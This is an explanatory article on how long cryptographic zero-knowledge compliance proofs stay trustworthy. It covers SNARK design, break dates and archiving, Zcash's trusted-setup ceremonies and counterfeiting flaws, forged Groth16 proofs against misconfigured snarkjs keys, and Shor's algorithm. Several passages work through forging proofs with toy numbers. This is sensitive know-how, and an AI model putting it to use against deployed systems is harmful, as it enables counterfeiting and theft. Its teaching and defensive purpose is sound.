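# How long cryptographic compliance proofs can be trusted, and how to replace their assumptions without losing the record

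## What a compliance proof guarantees and when the guarantee can expire

A compliance proof is a short cryptographic file that shows a computation obeyed a stated rule without revealing the computation. It applies zero-knowledge proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s and which became practical for general programs only in the 2010s. Regulators, courts and auditors could use such files to check conduct that an operator has good reason to keep private, such as the training of a commercial AI model or the choice of which tax returns to audit. The guarantee holds only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve, and some problems that cryptographers once relied on have since become easy. A rule meant to stay in force for centuries will probably outlast some of the cryptography used to prove compliance with it.

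Suppose a company adapts a language model to new data under a policy that allows only licensed examples and sets a quota for each category of data. The company publishes short fingerprints of the starting model, the data set and the policy. After training, it adds a fingerprint of the finished model and a proof. An inspector runs a small program that checks these files and accepts or rejects them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a system of this type. The public sees the fingerprints, the budgets and the fact that the training met the policy, while the examples, the gradients (the corrections worked out at each step) and the optimizer's internal state stay hidden. A company that swapped in a forbidden example, skipped an update or changed a training setting would fail the check, except with negligible probability. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026)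 lists a fine-tuning system whose proofs take under 200 milliseconds to check, although proving a single training step takes 17 to 31 seconds on two to four data-centre graphics processors.

Proposals to use such proofs for public accountability are older than the current AI industry. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed them for automated decisions by governments and companies, with the American diversity visa lottery as its worked example. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* addresses the harder case in which both the records and the rules are secret, and one of its goals is that nobody can back-date a record. For AI, the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a model provider fixes its training data and weights in advance, proves that training on the data produced the weights, and later answers auditors' questions about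 them with further proofs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) proposes proofs as evidence for auditors who must decide whether an AI system meets a regulation. The main obstacle has been the amount of computation that proving takes. In September 2026, *Beyond Training*, a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models in use, rated proofs of a model's outputs "Requires R&D" because proving takes orders of magnitude too much computation for the largest models. That rating may not last, since by November Xia and colleagues had listed a vendor's figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) per second, with proofs, for a model of 31 billion parameters on one graphics processor.

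### Statements, witnesses and commitments

*On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016) sets out the standard vocabulary compactly. The paper introduced Groth16, the pairing-based system with the smallest proofs in wide use. A rule becomes a *relation* R, a set of pairs (φ, w), where the *statement* φ is public and the *witness* w is the private data that makes the statement true. In the fine-tuning example, φ consists of the fingerprints, the policy and the budgets, and w is the complete record of the training run. Anyone who held both could test directly whether the pair belongs to R. The proof is meant to let an inspector who holds only φ reach the same conclusion.

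The fingerprints are *commitments*, which Kroll and colleagues compare to documents in sealed envelopes. A commitment is binding, because the sender cannot change the contents afterwards, and hiding, because nobody can read the contents from outside. Unlike an envelope, it needs no guard, and the sender can copy and publish it freely. With a commitment alone, a company could still commit to nonsense or refuse to reveal the contents when a court asks. Kroll and colleagues therefore pair commitments with a proof. The decision-maker commits to its policy, the input in a case and the outcome, then proves in zero knowledge that applying the policy to the input gives the outcome.

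A proof system for such statements should have these properties:

- **Completeness.** An honest prover with a valid witness can always produce a proof that the checking program accepts.
- **Soundness.** A cheating prover cannot obtain acceptance for a false statement, except with negligible probability.
- **Zero knowledge.** The proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement.

Groth's definition of soundness contains the clause that matters for an archive. It requires that, for every adversary whose running time is polynomial (roughly, within reach of a real computer as key sizes grow),

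Pr[ φ has no witness, and the program accepts (φ, π) ] ≈ 0,

where π is the file that the adversary submits. The definition gives no protection against an adversary with unlimited computing power. Thaler (2022), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, uses this limit to separate two things that everyday speech runs together. In a *proof* in the strict sense, no cheater can do better than a tiny chance of success, however powerful the cheater's computer. In an *argument*, accepted "proofs" of false statements exist, and security consists in the enormous cost of finding one. The compliance proofs discussed here are arguments, and the name "proof" is a convention.

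Short files push designers towards arguments because a short fingerprint cannot identify a record uniquely. A 32-byte fingerprint can take 2²⁵⁶ values, and far more training records than that are possible, so a typical fingerprint belongs to a vast number of records, some of which obey the rule and some of which break it. Binding therefore means only that nobody can find a second record with the same fingerprint. For the same reason, the statement "Some record with this fingerprint obeys the rule" is almost certainly true whatever the company did. The inspector needs to know that the company *had* such a record, so cryptographers ask for a stronger property called knowledge soundness, which means that an extraction procedure could recover a witness from the internal state of any prover that produces accepted files. A *SNARK*, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, has this property,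 and its proofs are short and quick to check, each consisting of a single message.

Even a perfect SNARK proves only that the relation, as written, was satisfied. Kroll and colleagues point out that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. The proof also does not show that the committed record describes what the company's machines actually did. Establishing that requires other evidence, such as inspection of the hardware.

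### How a SNARK is put together

Most SNARKs follow a recipe that Thaler describes in general form, and the quota from the fine-tuning example illustrates it. Suppose training uses n examples. The company sets a flag bᵢ to 1 if example i belongs to the restricted category and to 0 otherwise, keeps a running total of the flags, and publishes the final total so that the inspector can compare it with the quota. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. To stop the company from lowering the total by entering a value such as −1,000 as a flag, the rule must include the equation bᵢ(1 − bᵢ) = 0 for every i, which only 0 and 1 satisfy.

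Checking n equations one by one would be slow and would reveal the flags. The company instead finds a polynomial B with B(1) = b₁, B(2) = b₂ and so on up to n. The equations all hold exactly when B(X)(1 − B(X)) is zero at every point from 1 to n, and this happens exactly when Z(X) = (X − 1)(X − 2)…(X − n) divides it. The whole list of equations has become one identity, for some polynomial Q:

B(X) · (1 − B(X)) = Q(X) · Z(X).

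The inspector tests the identity at one random point r. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so a false identity passes with probability at most d/p. For a million examples, d is about two million, or 2²¹, so with p near 2¹²⁸ the cheater's chance is at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁷. A similar identity covers the running total.

The test works only if the company fixes B and Q before it learns r. Otherwise it could make up two numbers that satisfy the equation at that single point. A *polynomial commitment* enforces this order. It is a short value that fixes an entire polynomial, and the company can later disclose the polynomial's value at r with a short proof that it is correct. To keep the flags secret, the company first adds a random multiple of Z to B. This makes the value at r random but leaves the values at 1 to n unchanged, since Z is zero there.

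So far the scheme needs a live inspector who chooses r after seeing the commitments. A transcript would persuade nobody else because, as Thaler explains, a third party cannot tell whether the inspector really chose r afterwards or agreed on it with the company beforehand. The *Fiat–Shamir transform* removes the need for an inspector. The company computes r as a hash of the statement and the commitments, using a function whose output nobody can predict or steer. If the company alters a commitment to get a more convenient r, the hash gives a new unpredictable value. The company can keep trying, but each attempt has a 2⁻¹⁰⁷ chance of success, so even 2⁶⁰ attempts have a total chance of only about 2⁻⁴⁷.

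The hash must cover every value used in the final check. In March 2026 the security firm OtterSec disclosed that six proof systems, from six organizations, left out a value used in the verification equation, so a cheating prover could see the challenge before choosing that value. Ivezic (2026), in *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug*, notes that most of the repairs took one or two lines of code. Groth16 doesn't need the Fiat–Shamir step, because a setup procedure draws the secret random point once and publishes it only in encoded form. However, anyone who keeps the secret can forge proofs.

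The result is a file that the company can write once and others can verify much later without the company present (Vasudevan, 2021, lecture notes, *The Fiat-Shamir Transformation*). An archive of compliance proofs depends on this property, which also means that a reader may open the file after the original assumptions have stopped holding.

### The families and their assumptions

A SNARK's commitment, much more than its polynomial test, determines which hard problem it relies on. Designers can often pair the same test with different commitments. The table draws on the online textbook chapter *Choosing a SNARK*, a comparison Ethereum IPTF wrote for institutions that build private applications on the Ethereum blockchain, and newer figures for lattices.

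| Family | What must stay hard | Setup | Typical proof size | Exposure to quantum computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing-based (Groth16, PLONK with KZG commitments) | Discrete-logarithm problems on elliptic curves that have a bilinear map | Trusted: one per program for Groth16, one for many programs for PLONK with KZG | About 130 bytes to 2 kilobytes | Shor's algorithm breaks the assumption; larger curves only delay this |
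| Hash-based (STARKs and relatives) | Finding collisions in a hash function; the security level also depends on properties of an error-correcting code | No secret | About 50 to 250 kilobytes, more for proofs of whole programs | Grover's algorithm weakens the hash; larger parameters compensate |
| Lattice-based (Lattice Jolt, LaBRADOR) | Finding short vectors in a module lattice (the Module-SIS problem) | No secret | Under 100 kilobytes | No practical attack; a 2026 quantum algorithm affects related problems in theory |

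The lattice row has changed quickly. Ethereum IPTF still lists these systems as research and gives no typical sizes. The research arm of the venture firm a16z crypto has since released Lattice Jolt, which proves the execution of ordinary programs in under 100 kilobytes. Its *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs* puts other quantum-resistant systems of that kind at 200 to 600 kilobytes or more. Lattice Jolt lacked zero knowledge at release, which is a serious gap for a compliance proof because the inspector might learn part of the record. A companion paper was to add it. In *A Toolkit for Succinct Lattice-Based Zero Knowledge Proofs*, Biasioli, Bolboceanu and colleagues (2026) built and measured a way to add zero knowledge to LaBRADOR, an earlier lattice system, so the gap does not seem inherent to lattice systems.

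The quantum column should also have a date. On November 30, 2026, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* reported a new quantum algorithm for certain module-lattice problems. At the sizes in current standards, the algorithm takes vastly more computation than older attacks, which are already infeasible. The problems the group names are versions of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, which are closely related to Module-SIS.

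A stored proof can be harder to classify than it appears from the table. To save space, many systems produce a large hash-based proof and then use a pairing-based SNARK to prove that the hash-based proof passed its check. Ethereum IPTF points out that this wrapper brings back the pairing assumptions. An archive that kept only the small outer proof therefore holds a pairing-based proof, whatever cryptography the inner proof used.

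### The same file before and after the break date

An assumption's *break date* is the first day on which someone can forge proofs under it. Suppose a company publishes a compliance proof in 2030, an inspector checks it that week, and the break date falls in 2045. In 2030 nobody could have produced a file that passed the check without a valid witness, so the inspector had good evidence. The break in 2045 does not make the inspector's judgement wrong.

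When a historian opens the file in 2060, the checking program still accepts it. But by then a forger can produce an accepted file for a company that broke the rule, write "2030" at the top and slip it into the archive. Nothing in the bytes shows their age. With Groth16, even close examination of the proof cannot reveal whether its maker had a witness. Groth16's definition of zero knowledge requires a simulator, a procedure that uses the setup secret in place of the witness and, for any true statement, outputs proofs with exactly the same probabilities as an honest prover.

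The loss is easy to state in terms of odds. Acceptance should raise the historian's odds that the company complied by the factor

Pr(accepted file | company complied) / Pr(accepted file | company did not comply).

Before the break date, the denominator is negligible and the factor is enormous. Afterwards, if a dishonest company would go to the trouble of forging, the denominator is about as large as the numerator, so the factor is close to 1 and the historian learns almost nothing. Independent evidence that the file existed in 2044 makes the factor large again, because it limits the forger to the methods of 2044. Like Thaler's third party with the transcript, the historian needs to know the order of events and cannot establish it from the document alone.

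Kroll and colleagues had already suggested publishing commitments in a newspaper or the *Federal Register*, the American government's official journal, to establish a reliable date. Cryptographic time-stamps do this more cheaply, although they too rest on assumptions that can fail. Ivezic reports that a June 2026 analysis by the cryptologist Andreas Renz distinguishes two problems that arise when a proof system is broken. *Forward forgery* means that a checking program still in service accepts new false proofs. *Retroactive trust erosion* means that old proofs lose weight as evidence once nobody can tell them from forgeries. On a blockchain whose history remains intact, the recorded order of events can still show that a proof was accepted before the break. The erosion is worst for proofs that were only kept in storage, as every proof in a compliance archive without dated entries would be.

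The date has to cover the statement, the commitments and the proof together. If the company dated only its commitments, it could wait until 2045 and then forge a proof that an old, incriminating record had obeyed the rule. The archive also needs a trustworthy copy of the checking program and its parameters. Kroll and colleagues expect that a court may one day order the decision-maker to open its commitments. If binding has failed by then, the company can open an authentic commitment from 2030 to a record it has just made up, even if the proof is dated. To prevent this, someone must also have fixed the record's contents by other means before binding failed.

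Nobody knows the break date exactly. A government or a company may find an attack and keep it secret, so forging may begin years before the public learns of the attack. Inspectors who check proofs in that interval will be wrongly confident in the results. A later reader who wants to be safe must reject proofs issued after the earliest plausible break date, including some honest ones. Archives must also choose a policy. Ivezic contrasts accepting any proof that was valid under the checking program in force when it was issued with requiring that a proof remain valid under the current program. The more lenient policy is defensible only where the archive can show when each proof was issued.

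### What expires, and what can still be repaired

New proofs can no longer be trusted from the break date on. The fix is to stop accepting proofs of the broken kind and require another kind. An operator can do this late, but any forgeries accepted in the meantime will have got through. Ivezic observes that the exposure lasts as long as the checking program is in use. A program left running remains open to forgery even if every honest company moved to something newer long ago.

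The deadline for preserving old proofs as evidence is different. They must be protected before the break date, because evidence of age created afterwards cannot show that the file existed earlier. The one partial exception is when the company still holds the witness, since it can then prove the statement again under a newer assumption or hand over the record. If an inspector checks the complete record line by line, no amount of computing power can make a rule-breaking record pass. But the inspector must also know that the record is the original, so this route depends on a commitment that is still binding or on a separately dated copy.

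A proof's secrecy can outlast its soundness. Groth16 is sound only against adversaries with limited computing power, but by Groth's theorem its zero knowledge is *perfect*, which means it holds against any adversary. A quantum computer that could forge new proofs would still learn nothing about the witness from an old one, provided that the setup and the prover's random choices were made properly. *Choosing a SNARK* warns that an adversary can collect today's proofs and later use a quantum computer to extract the witness, which conflicts with Groth's theorem in the case of a Groth16 proof on its own. *Post-Quantum Threats to Ethereum Privacy* makes a distinction similar to the theorem's, treating forged proofs as a threat to authenticity rather than privacy.

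Much of the data kept with a proof can be exposed if the cryptography protecting it is later broken. Some commitments hide their contents only from adversaries with limited computing power, and encrypted copies of the record usually have the same weakness. a16z crypto's *Quantum computing and blockchains* treats encryption as urgent because an adversary can store encrypted data now and read it after a break, an attack that does not work on signatures. Once someone has copied the data, neither a new proof system nor a reliable date can make it secret again. An archive that keeps an encrypted witness with each proof, so that its staff can prove the statement again later, therefore takes on a disclosure risk that a perfectly zero-knowledge proof alone would not create.

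## The Zcash setup ceremonies and the flaw that allowed counterfeiting

Pairing-based proofs can fail even if nobody makes progress on the mathematical problems behind them. Their public parameters are generated from a secret number, and anyone who keeps a copy of it can forge proofs from the day the system launches. Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, has faced this risk and several related ones. Its *shielded* payments hide the sender, the recipient and the amount, while a SNARK shows that each payment obeys the rules, above all that nobody may create money. Each shielded payment is in effect a small compliance proof, and forging one produces counterfeit coins.

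### Why the parameters need a secret

KZG commitments, which Aniket Kate, Gregory Zaverucha and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2010, fix a polynomial by recording its value at a point τ (tau) that nobody knows. The *encoding* of a number x, written [x], is the point on an elliptic curve that results from adding a fixed starting point to itself x times. Anyone can add two encoded numbers or multiply one by a known number, but getting x back from [x] is a discrete-logarithm problem. With a pairing e, anyone given [a], [b], [c] and [d] can also test whether ab = cd by checking that e([a], [b]) = e([c], [d]).

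The setup publishes the *powers of tau*, [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on up to [τᵈ]. To commit to a polynomial f(X) = a₀ + a₁X + … + a_dXᵈ, a company combines them into

F = a₀[1] + a₁[τ] + … + a_d[τᵈ] = [f(τ)],

which is a single curve point however long the polynomial is. To show later that f(z) = y, the company uses the fact that X − z divides f(X) − y exactly when f(z) = y. It works out the quotient q(X) = (f(X) − y)/(X − z) and sends π = [q(τ)]. The inspector accepts if

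e(F − [y], [1]) = e(π, [τ] − [z]).

In ordinary numbers, this equation tests whether f(τ) − y = q(τ) · (τ − z).

*SoK*, a survey of trusted setups by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, explains why a secret is hard to avoid here. Some schemes need only a few unrelated curve points, which anyone can derive by hashing a public constant. The powers of tau, however, must be related to one another in an exact way, so someone must know τ, or a share of it, to compute them. Developers accept the risk because systems with such a setup have the smallest proofs and the fastest verification.

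An example with small numbers shows the danger. Suppose all arithmetic is modulo 101, τ = 6, and the company's polynomial is f(X) = 2X² + 3X + 5, where f(1) is the number of restricted examples in its training data. The true number is 10, and the commitment is F = [f(6)] = [95]. To open the commitment honestly at z = 1, the company divides f(X) − 10 by X − 1, gets 2X + 5, and sends π = [2 · 6 + 5] = [17]. The check passes because 95 − 10 = 85 and 17 × (6 − 1) = 85.

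Now suppose the company has learned that τ = 6 and wants to report no restricted examples at all. It needs a π with 95 − 0 = π × 5, so it sends [19], and the inspector accepts. To report three examples it would send [79], since 79 × 5 = 395, which leaves 92 on division by 101, and 95 − 3 is also 92. In general,

π = [(f(τ) − y)/(τ − z)]

opens the unchanged commitment to any value y.

A company that does not know τ cannot do this division, and dividing the polynomials leaves a remainder when y is false. An outsider who could forge the false opening above could combine it with the honest one to compute [1/(τ − z)]. Subtracting the honest opening from the false one gives [19 − 17] = [2], and dividing by 10, the difference between the claimed values, gives [1/5], which is [1/(τ − z)]. The *q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption* is that nobody can produce such a value from the powers of tau alone.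 With only 101 candidates, anyone could find τ by trial, but real systems use primes of about 77 digits.

Groth16 uses a different equation with the same weakness. Its setup draws further secrets α, β, γ and δ, and a proof consists of three points, [a], [b] and [c]. As zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* sets out, the inspector computes a point [v] from the public statement and makes one check with pairings. In ordinary numbers, it is

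ab = αβ + vγ + cδ.

Someone who knows the setup secrets can pick a and b at random and solve for c without any witness.

This forger follows the same procedure as the simulator behind Groth16's zero knowledge, so the file shows no sign of the forgery. *Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2018) describes how the same trapdoor allows both simulation and forgery. KZG openings leave even less to examine, because only one π passes the check for a given commitment, point and value. The inspector could detect the forgery by reading the polynomial, but zero knowledge is meant to keep the polynomial hidden. In Zcash, counterfeit coins inside the shielded system therefore look like any others.

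### Splitting τ among six people

If one trusted person generated τ and published its powers, they could promise to delete τ but could not prove they had done so, because ordinary digital data can be copied without leaving a trace. Setup protocols therefore split τ into shares whose product is τ.

In the toy system, the first participant picks 4 and publishes [4] and [4²]. The second picks 9 and multiplies the first value by 9 and the second by 9² to get [36] and [36²], without knowing the 4. *Lite-PoT* (2025) calls this property *re-randomizability*. The third participant does the same with 17. Since 4 × 9 × 17 = 612, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 101, the final values are [6] and [6²]. If the third participant deletes the 17, the other two can learn only the product 36 by pooling their shares. Every τ from 1 to 100 is still possible, because each corresponds to exactly one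 value of the missing share. To recover τ, they would have to solve the discrete-logarithm problem, like any outsider.

Zcash held its first *ceremony*, the term for a real run of such a protocol, on October 21–23, 2016. The six participants were Zcash's founder Zooko Wilcox, Andrew Miller, Peter Van Valkenburgh, Derek Hinch of the security firm NCC Group, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, and someone using the pseudonym John Dobbertin. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* describes their precautions. Each participant bought a new computer, removed its radios before turning it on for the first time, and never connected it to a network. Data went in and out on write-once DVDs, so an intruder who took over the computer could not erase the traces. The organizers posted a chain of hashes of all the messages to Twitter and the Internet Archive and time-stamped it in the Bitcoin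 blockchain.

Every participant first had to publish a hash that fixed their share, so that nobody could choose one in response to the others. Nobody could therefore leave early, and the ceremony took about 27 hours, according to Zcash's account. Wilcox conceded that outsiders had no proof of what happened. The six could have staged the event, including the video, and secretly combined their shares.

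### Larger ceremonies and later contributors

Critics of the 2016 ceremony focused on how few people took part (Pruden and Matlala, 2021). For its 2018 Sapling upgrade, Zcash used a new protocol that let people join, contribute and leave. A general *Powers of Tau* phase received 87 contributions between November 2017 and April 2018, and a second phase, specific to Zcash's programs, received more than 90 (Electric Coin Company, *Completion of the Sapling MPC*, 2018). Each phase needed at least one honest contributor.

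Adding contributors makes a ceremony safer only to the extent that their failures are independent. If each of six people had an independent one-in-four chance of leaking their share, the chance that all six leaked would be 1 in 4,096, and with 87 people it would be negligible. But a fault in software they all ran could still expose every share. Contributors to the Powers of Tau therefore varied their methods. One wrote a separate implementation of the software, and two others flew in a plane with radioactive material to seed their random number generator.

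Ethereum's KZG ceremony of 2023 was much larger, with 141,416 contributions over 208 days (Ethereum Foundation, 2024), though many came from linked addresses under one person's control. Repeat contributions did not harm the result, but the total overstates the number of independent people. The 14 "special contributions" may provide more assurance, since their makers documented unusual hardware, software and sources of randomness, including a satellite and a chemical explosion.

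An honest share also has to end up in the parameters people use. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) describes simple attacks that are possible when this goes unchecked, and recommends that either every user or every participant verify the final parameters. The protocol's designers had left verification to the coordinator and any interested volunteers, partly because checking a single contribution could take 55 minutes.

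Groth and colleagues designed a SNARK with *updatable* parameters, which anyone can re-randomize at any time, so the setup never has to close. Soundness holds if at least one contributor was honest. *Snarky Ceremonies* lists Sonic, Marlin and PLONK as more efficient successors. *Perpetual Powers of Tau*, a ceremony for programs of up to 2²⁸ constraints, has been taking contributions since 2019. A regulator that distrusts all the earlier contributors can contribute a secret share, delete its copy, and rely on the new parameters from then on.

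An update does not make existing proofs more secure. Suppose a fourth participant joins the toy setup ten years later with the share 5, so that τ becomes 30. The earlier honest opening was F = [95], y = 10 and π = [17]. Under the new parameters, the inspector compares 95 − 10 = 85 with 17 × (30 − 1) = 493, which leaves a remainder of 89 when divided by 101. These differ, so the inspector rejects the proof. The inspector can check it only with the old parameters, and under those anyone who knows that τ was 6 can still send the forged proof [19].

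If the company has kept the polynomial, it can make a new commitment, [f(30)] = [77], and open it to 10 with [65]. Nobody without the polynomial can convert the old commitment, [95], into [77]. The inspector also needs evidence that both commitments contain the same polynomial, and the company has to provide it before the old τ leaks or rely on an independently dated copy. Having more contributors does not protect against a quantum computer, which could recover τ from the published parameters, as *Six Teams Shipped the Same ZK Verifier Bug* explains.

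### Surplus values in the 2016 parameters

On March 1, 2018, the Zcash cryptographer Ariel Gabizon found a mistake in BCTV14, the proof system behind the original Zcash, named after its designers, Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza, and the year 2014. BCTV14 was a variant of an earlier SNARK, Pinocchio, but its procedure for generating public parameters produced some values that Pinocchio did not have and BCTV14 did not need. *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) showed that these values let anyone turn a valid proof for one public input into a proof for any other.

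In a simplified version, the inspector computes a number *v* from the public input, adds it to a number *a* from the proof, and tests the sum. The proof must also contain *k* × *a*, where *k* is a setup secret, to stop the prover from tampering with the public part. The parameters should supply multiples of *k* only for the values that represent private data, so that a prover can build *a* only from those values. BCTV14's surplus values were the multiples of *k* for the public part.

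Suppose a valid proof has v = 20 and a = 30, and a forger wants it to support a different input, for which v = 24. Lowering a to 26 keeps the sum at 50. The forger must then supply k × 26 without knowing k. The valid proof already contains k × 30 and the surplus values give k × 4, so the forger can subtract one from the other to get k × 26. These numbers appear only as encodings, but encodings can be subtracted too. The forger never needs τ or anybody's share, so the flaw would have existed even if all six participants had behaved perfectly.

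The surplus values were in the ceremony's public transcript. The four people at the company who knew of the problem decided to hide the repair inside the planned Sapling upgrade. The company took the transcript offline and kept up a cover story that someone had deleted it by accident (Sophos, *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting*, 2019). Sapling went live on October 28, 2018, with new parameters and Groth16 in place of BCTV14. The company warned two other affected currencies, Komodo and Horizen, in November and told the public on February 5, 2019.

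Meanwhile, people outside the circle had begun asking for the transcript, and the company eventually rebuilt it from DVDs the participants had kept. The forum thread *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored*, which still attributes the loss to accidental deletion, explains why the transcript matters. The transcript shows that the hashes the six participants published lead to the parameters in use, although it cannot show that the six did not collude. Without it, an intruder could have swapped in parameters with a known trapdoor.

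The transcript is awkward to archive because it proved the parameters' origin but also contained the information needed for counterfeiting. After the disclosure, Miller remarked that the risk would have been greater if the team had distributed the transcript more widely. Destroying it permanently would have removed the evidence of a proper setup, and leaving it online would have let anyone who noticed the flaw counterfeit Zcash. Because write-once discs remained in private hands, the company could withhold the file and later restore it, although it had already been public for about 18 months.

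Hackett (2019) reported in *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* that the company conceded it could not be sure whether anyone had used the flaw. Wilcox thought it unlikely, since few people understood the mathematics well enough and the team had seen no unusually large transfers.

### The turnstile

Wilcox had already proposed in 2016 that Zcash add a way to detect counterfeiting from any cause. Zcash keeps shielded coins in separate *pools*, one for each generation of its technology. Payments within a pool are private, but the amounts entering and leaving it are public, so anyone can keep a running total of its balance. *Prohibit Negative Shielded Chain Value Pool Balances* (Bowe and Hopwood, 2019) introduced a rule based on this total, which Zcash users call the *turnstile*. The network must reject any block of transactions that would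 take more out of a pool than people have put in.

Suppose users have deposited 1,000 coins in a pool and withdrawn 400. A forger inside the pool can create a million coins but can withdraw at most 600, so the number of coins in the whole system stays correct. If the forger withdraws those 600 first, the network will refuse withdrawals by the honest owners of the remaining coins, and they will bear the loss.

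The turnstile uses only addition and public records, so it works whatever is wrong with the proofs. However, it is a poor detector of counterfeiting, because a balance that never reaches zero doesn't rule out a forger who withdrew modest sums. For example, if the owners of 50 coins have lost their keys, a forger can withdraw 50 coins and still leave enough for every owner who can make a withdrawal.

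Zcash needed this protection again in 2026, after a different kind of failure. Its Orchard pool uses Halo 2, a proof system without a trusted setup. On May 29, the researcher Taylor Hornby, working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, found that the program defining a valid Orchard payment omitted a necessary check. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby report in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (2026) that a test exploit produced unlimited counterfeit coins and that the flaw had been live since May 2022. They think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier, but say that cryptography alone cannot determine whether anyone did.

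Developers closed the hole within days. In July the network opened a new pool, Ironwood, and stopped accepting deposits into Orchard, which then held about 3.66 million coins. Those coins can leave only through the turnstile. One forum reader objected that a forger could move fake coins out before the honest owners moved theirs. That is a valid concern for individual owners, but the total that leaves Orchard still cannot exceed what went in. Ironwood came with a computer-checked proof that its own balances add up, under stated cryptographic assumptions.

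### Two Groth16 systems without a finished setup

The first known thefts using forged SNARKs required neither a leaked secret nor a flaw in a published proof system. Rekt's *Default Settings* reports that someone emptied a small privacy pool called Veil Cash around February 20, 2026. A single transaction made 29 withdrawals of 0.1 ether, each with a forged Groth16 proof. Days later, the same fault turned up in Foom, a lottery application.

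Both teams had built their systems with snarkjs, a popular tool for Groth16. A snarkjs setup begins with the general powers of tau and then needs at least one contribution specific to the program, which randomizes δ. Until somebody contributes, the tool fills in γ and δ with the same placeholder, the encoding of 1. Both teams had left out that step. With γ = δ = 1, the Groth16 check reduces to

ab = αβ + v + c,

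and a forger can satisfy it with a = α, b = β and c = −v. The forger does not need to know α or β as numbers, since their encodings are in the public verification key and copying them is enough. Honest proofs also pass under such a key, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault.

Accounts of the Foom case differ. zkSecurity, one of whose members took part, describes a rescue by well-meaning hackers who withdrew about $1.4 million before a thief could. Rekt's *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) puts the loss at $2.26 million and says attackers were draining the application until the rescuers stepped in. A scan of other blockchain programs found a few more keys with the same defect, none of which protected significant sums. A change to snarkjs proposed on GitHub (2026) would make its verifier reject any key in which γ equals δ. An archive could make the same comparison with almost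 no effort before accepting a key, and could also ask for the record of contributions.

### Retiring parameters and counting outside the proof

Zcash's first parameters remained a danger to Zcash until its network stopped accepting proofs made under them, even though the ceremony's computers were destroyed in 2016. Other projects that relied on the same ceremony stayed exposed until they changed their software, and a smaller currency, Bitcoin Private, was apparently still vulnerable on the day the flaw was publicly disclosed. A regulator that replaces its parameters therefore needs a list of every agency, contractor and court still running the old checking program.

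An archive must keep the old program to read old proofs. For proofs made under retired parameters, it also needs independent evidence of their age, as it would after any other break. That evidence doesn't help if someone kept τ from the start, because they could have forged a proof and dated it as promptly as an honest company would.

For that case, a limit like the turnstile is useful wherever a rule concerns something that officials can count for themselves. In the American visa lottery, which Kroll and colleagues used as their example, the law caps the number of visas. A forged proof of a fair draw could give visas to the wrong people, but it could not raise the total as long as consulates keep their own count. A licensor could likewise compare the number of examples in a company's proofs with the number it has sold to that company. Officials have no such total to check when the rule is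 that a model's training data must contain no forbidden example, and a single forged proof could hide any number of violations. The regulator would then have to open a sample of the underlying records.

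## Google's 2026 estimate for breaking elliptic curves, and the proof that certified it

A large quantum computer could recover a setup secret from the public parameters alone, using Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm, even if every participant in the ceremony had destroyed their share. In March 2026 a team from Google, the University of California at Berkeley, Stanford and the Ethereum Foundation reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) that such a computer could be about twenty times smaller than earlier work had suggested. The team kept the method secret and published a zero-knowledge proof of the computing resources it needs. Within weeks, outsiders had produced a false proof of the same kind that passed verification.

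### How Shor's algorithm finds τ

In the toy system used for the Zcash ceremony, arithmetic is modulo 101 and the public parameters include [1] and [τ], with τ = 6. Anyone can choose two numbers a and b and compute the point a[1] + b[τ], which is [a + 6b]. The pairs (10, 0) and (4, 1) both give [10]. Someone who found these two pairs without knowing τ could recover the secret by solving 10 = 4 + τ. Pollard's rho, the standard attack on ordinary computers, searches for two pairs that give the same point. On a 256-bit curve, the search takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, according to ecdlp.live's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?*, a public table of the resources required for attacks.

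Shor's algorithm uses the same sum but never has to find two matching pairs. It relies on *qubits*, the quantum version of bits. A register of qubits can hold a *superposition*, a combination of many numbers at once, although measuring it returns only one of them at random. For the toy system, the steps are:

1. The computer puts two registers into an equal superposition of all 101 × 101 pairs (a, b).
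2. It computes a[1] + b[τ] into a third register, for all the pairs together.
3. It measures the third register and gets one point, say [10]. The first two registers now hold only the 101 pairs with a + 6b = 10, such as (10, 0), (4, 1) and (99, 2). Measuring them at this stage would give a single random pair, which is useless on its own.
4. It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the two registers. The weight of each possible result (u, v) becomes proportional to the sum of ω^(b(v − 6u)) over all b, where ω is a complex number with ω¹⁰¹ = 1. The terms cancel out unless v = 6u modulo 101.
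5. It measures the registers and gets, for example, (20, 19). Dividing 19 by 20 modulo 101 gives 6, because 20 × 6 = 120, which leaves 19.

The run fails only if u is 0, and then the attacker repeats it. Real machines count in powers of two, so the relation between u and v holds only approximately, and an ordinary computer has to correct the result. The attacker can confirm the answer by computing [6] and comparing it with the published [τ].

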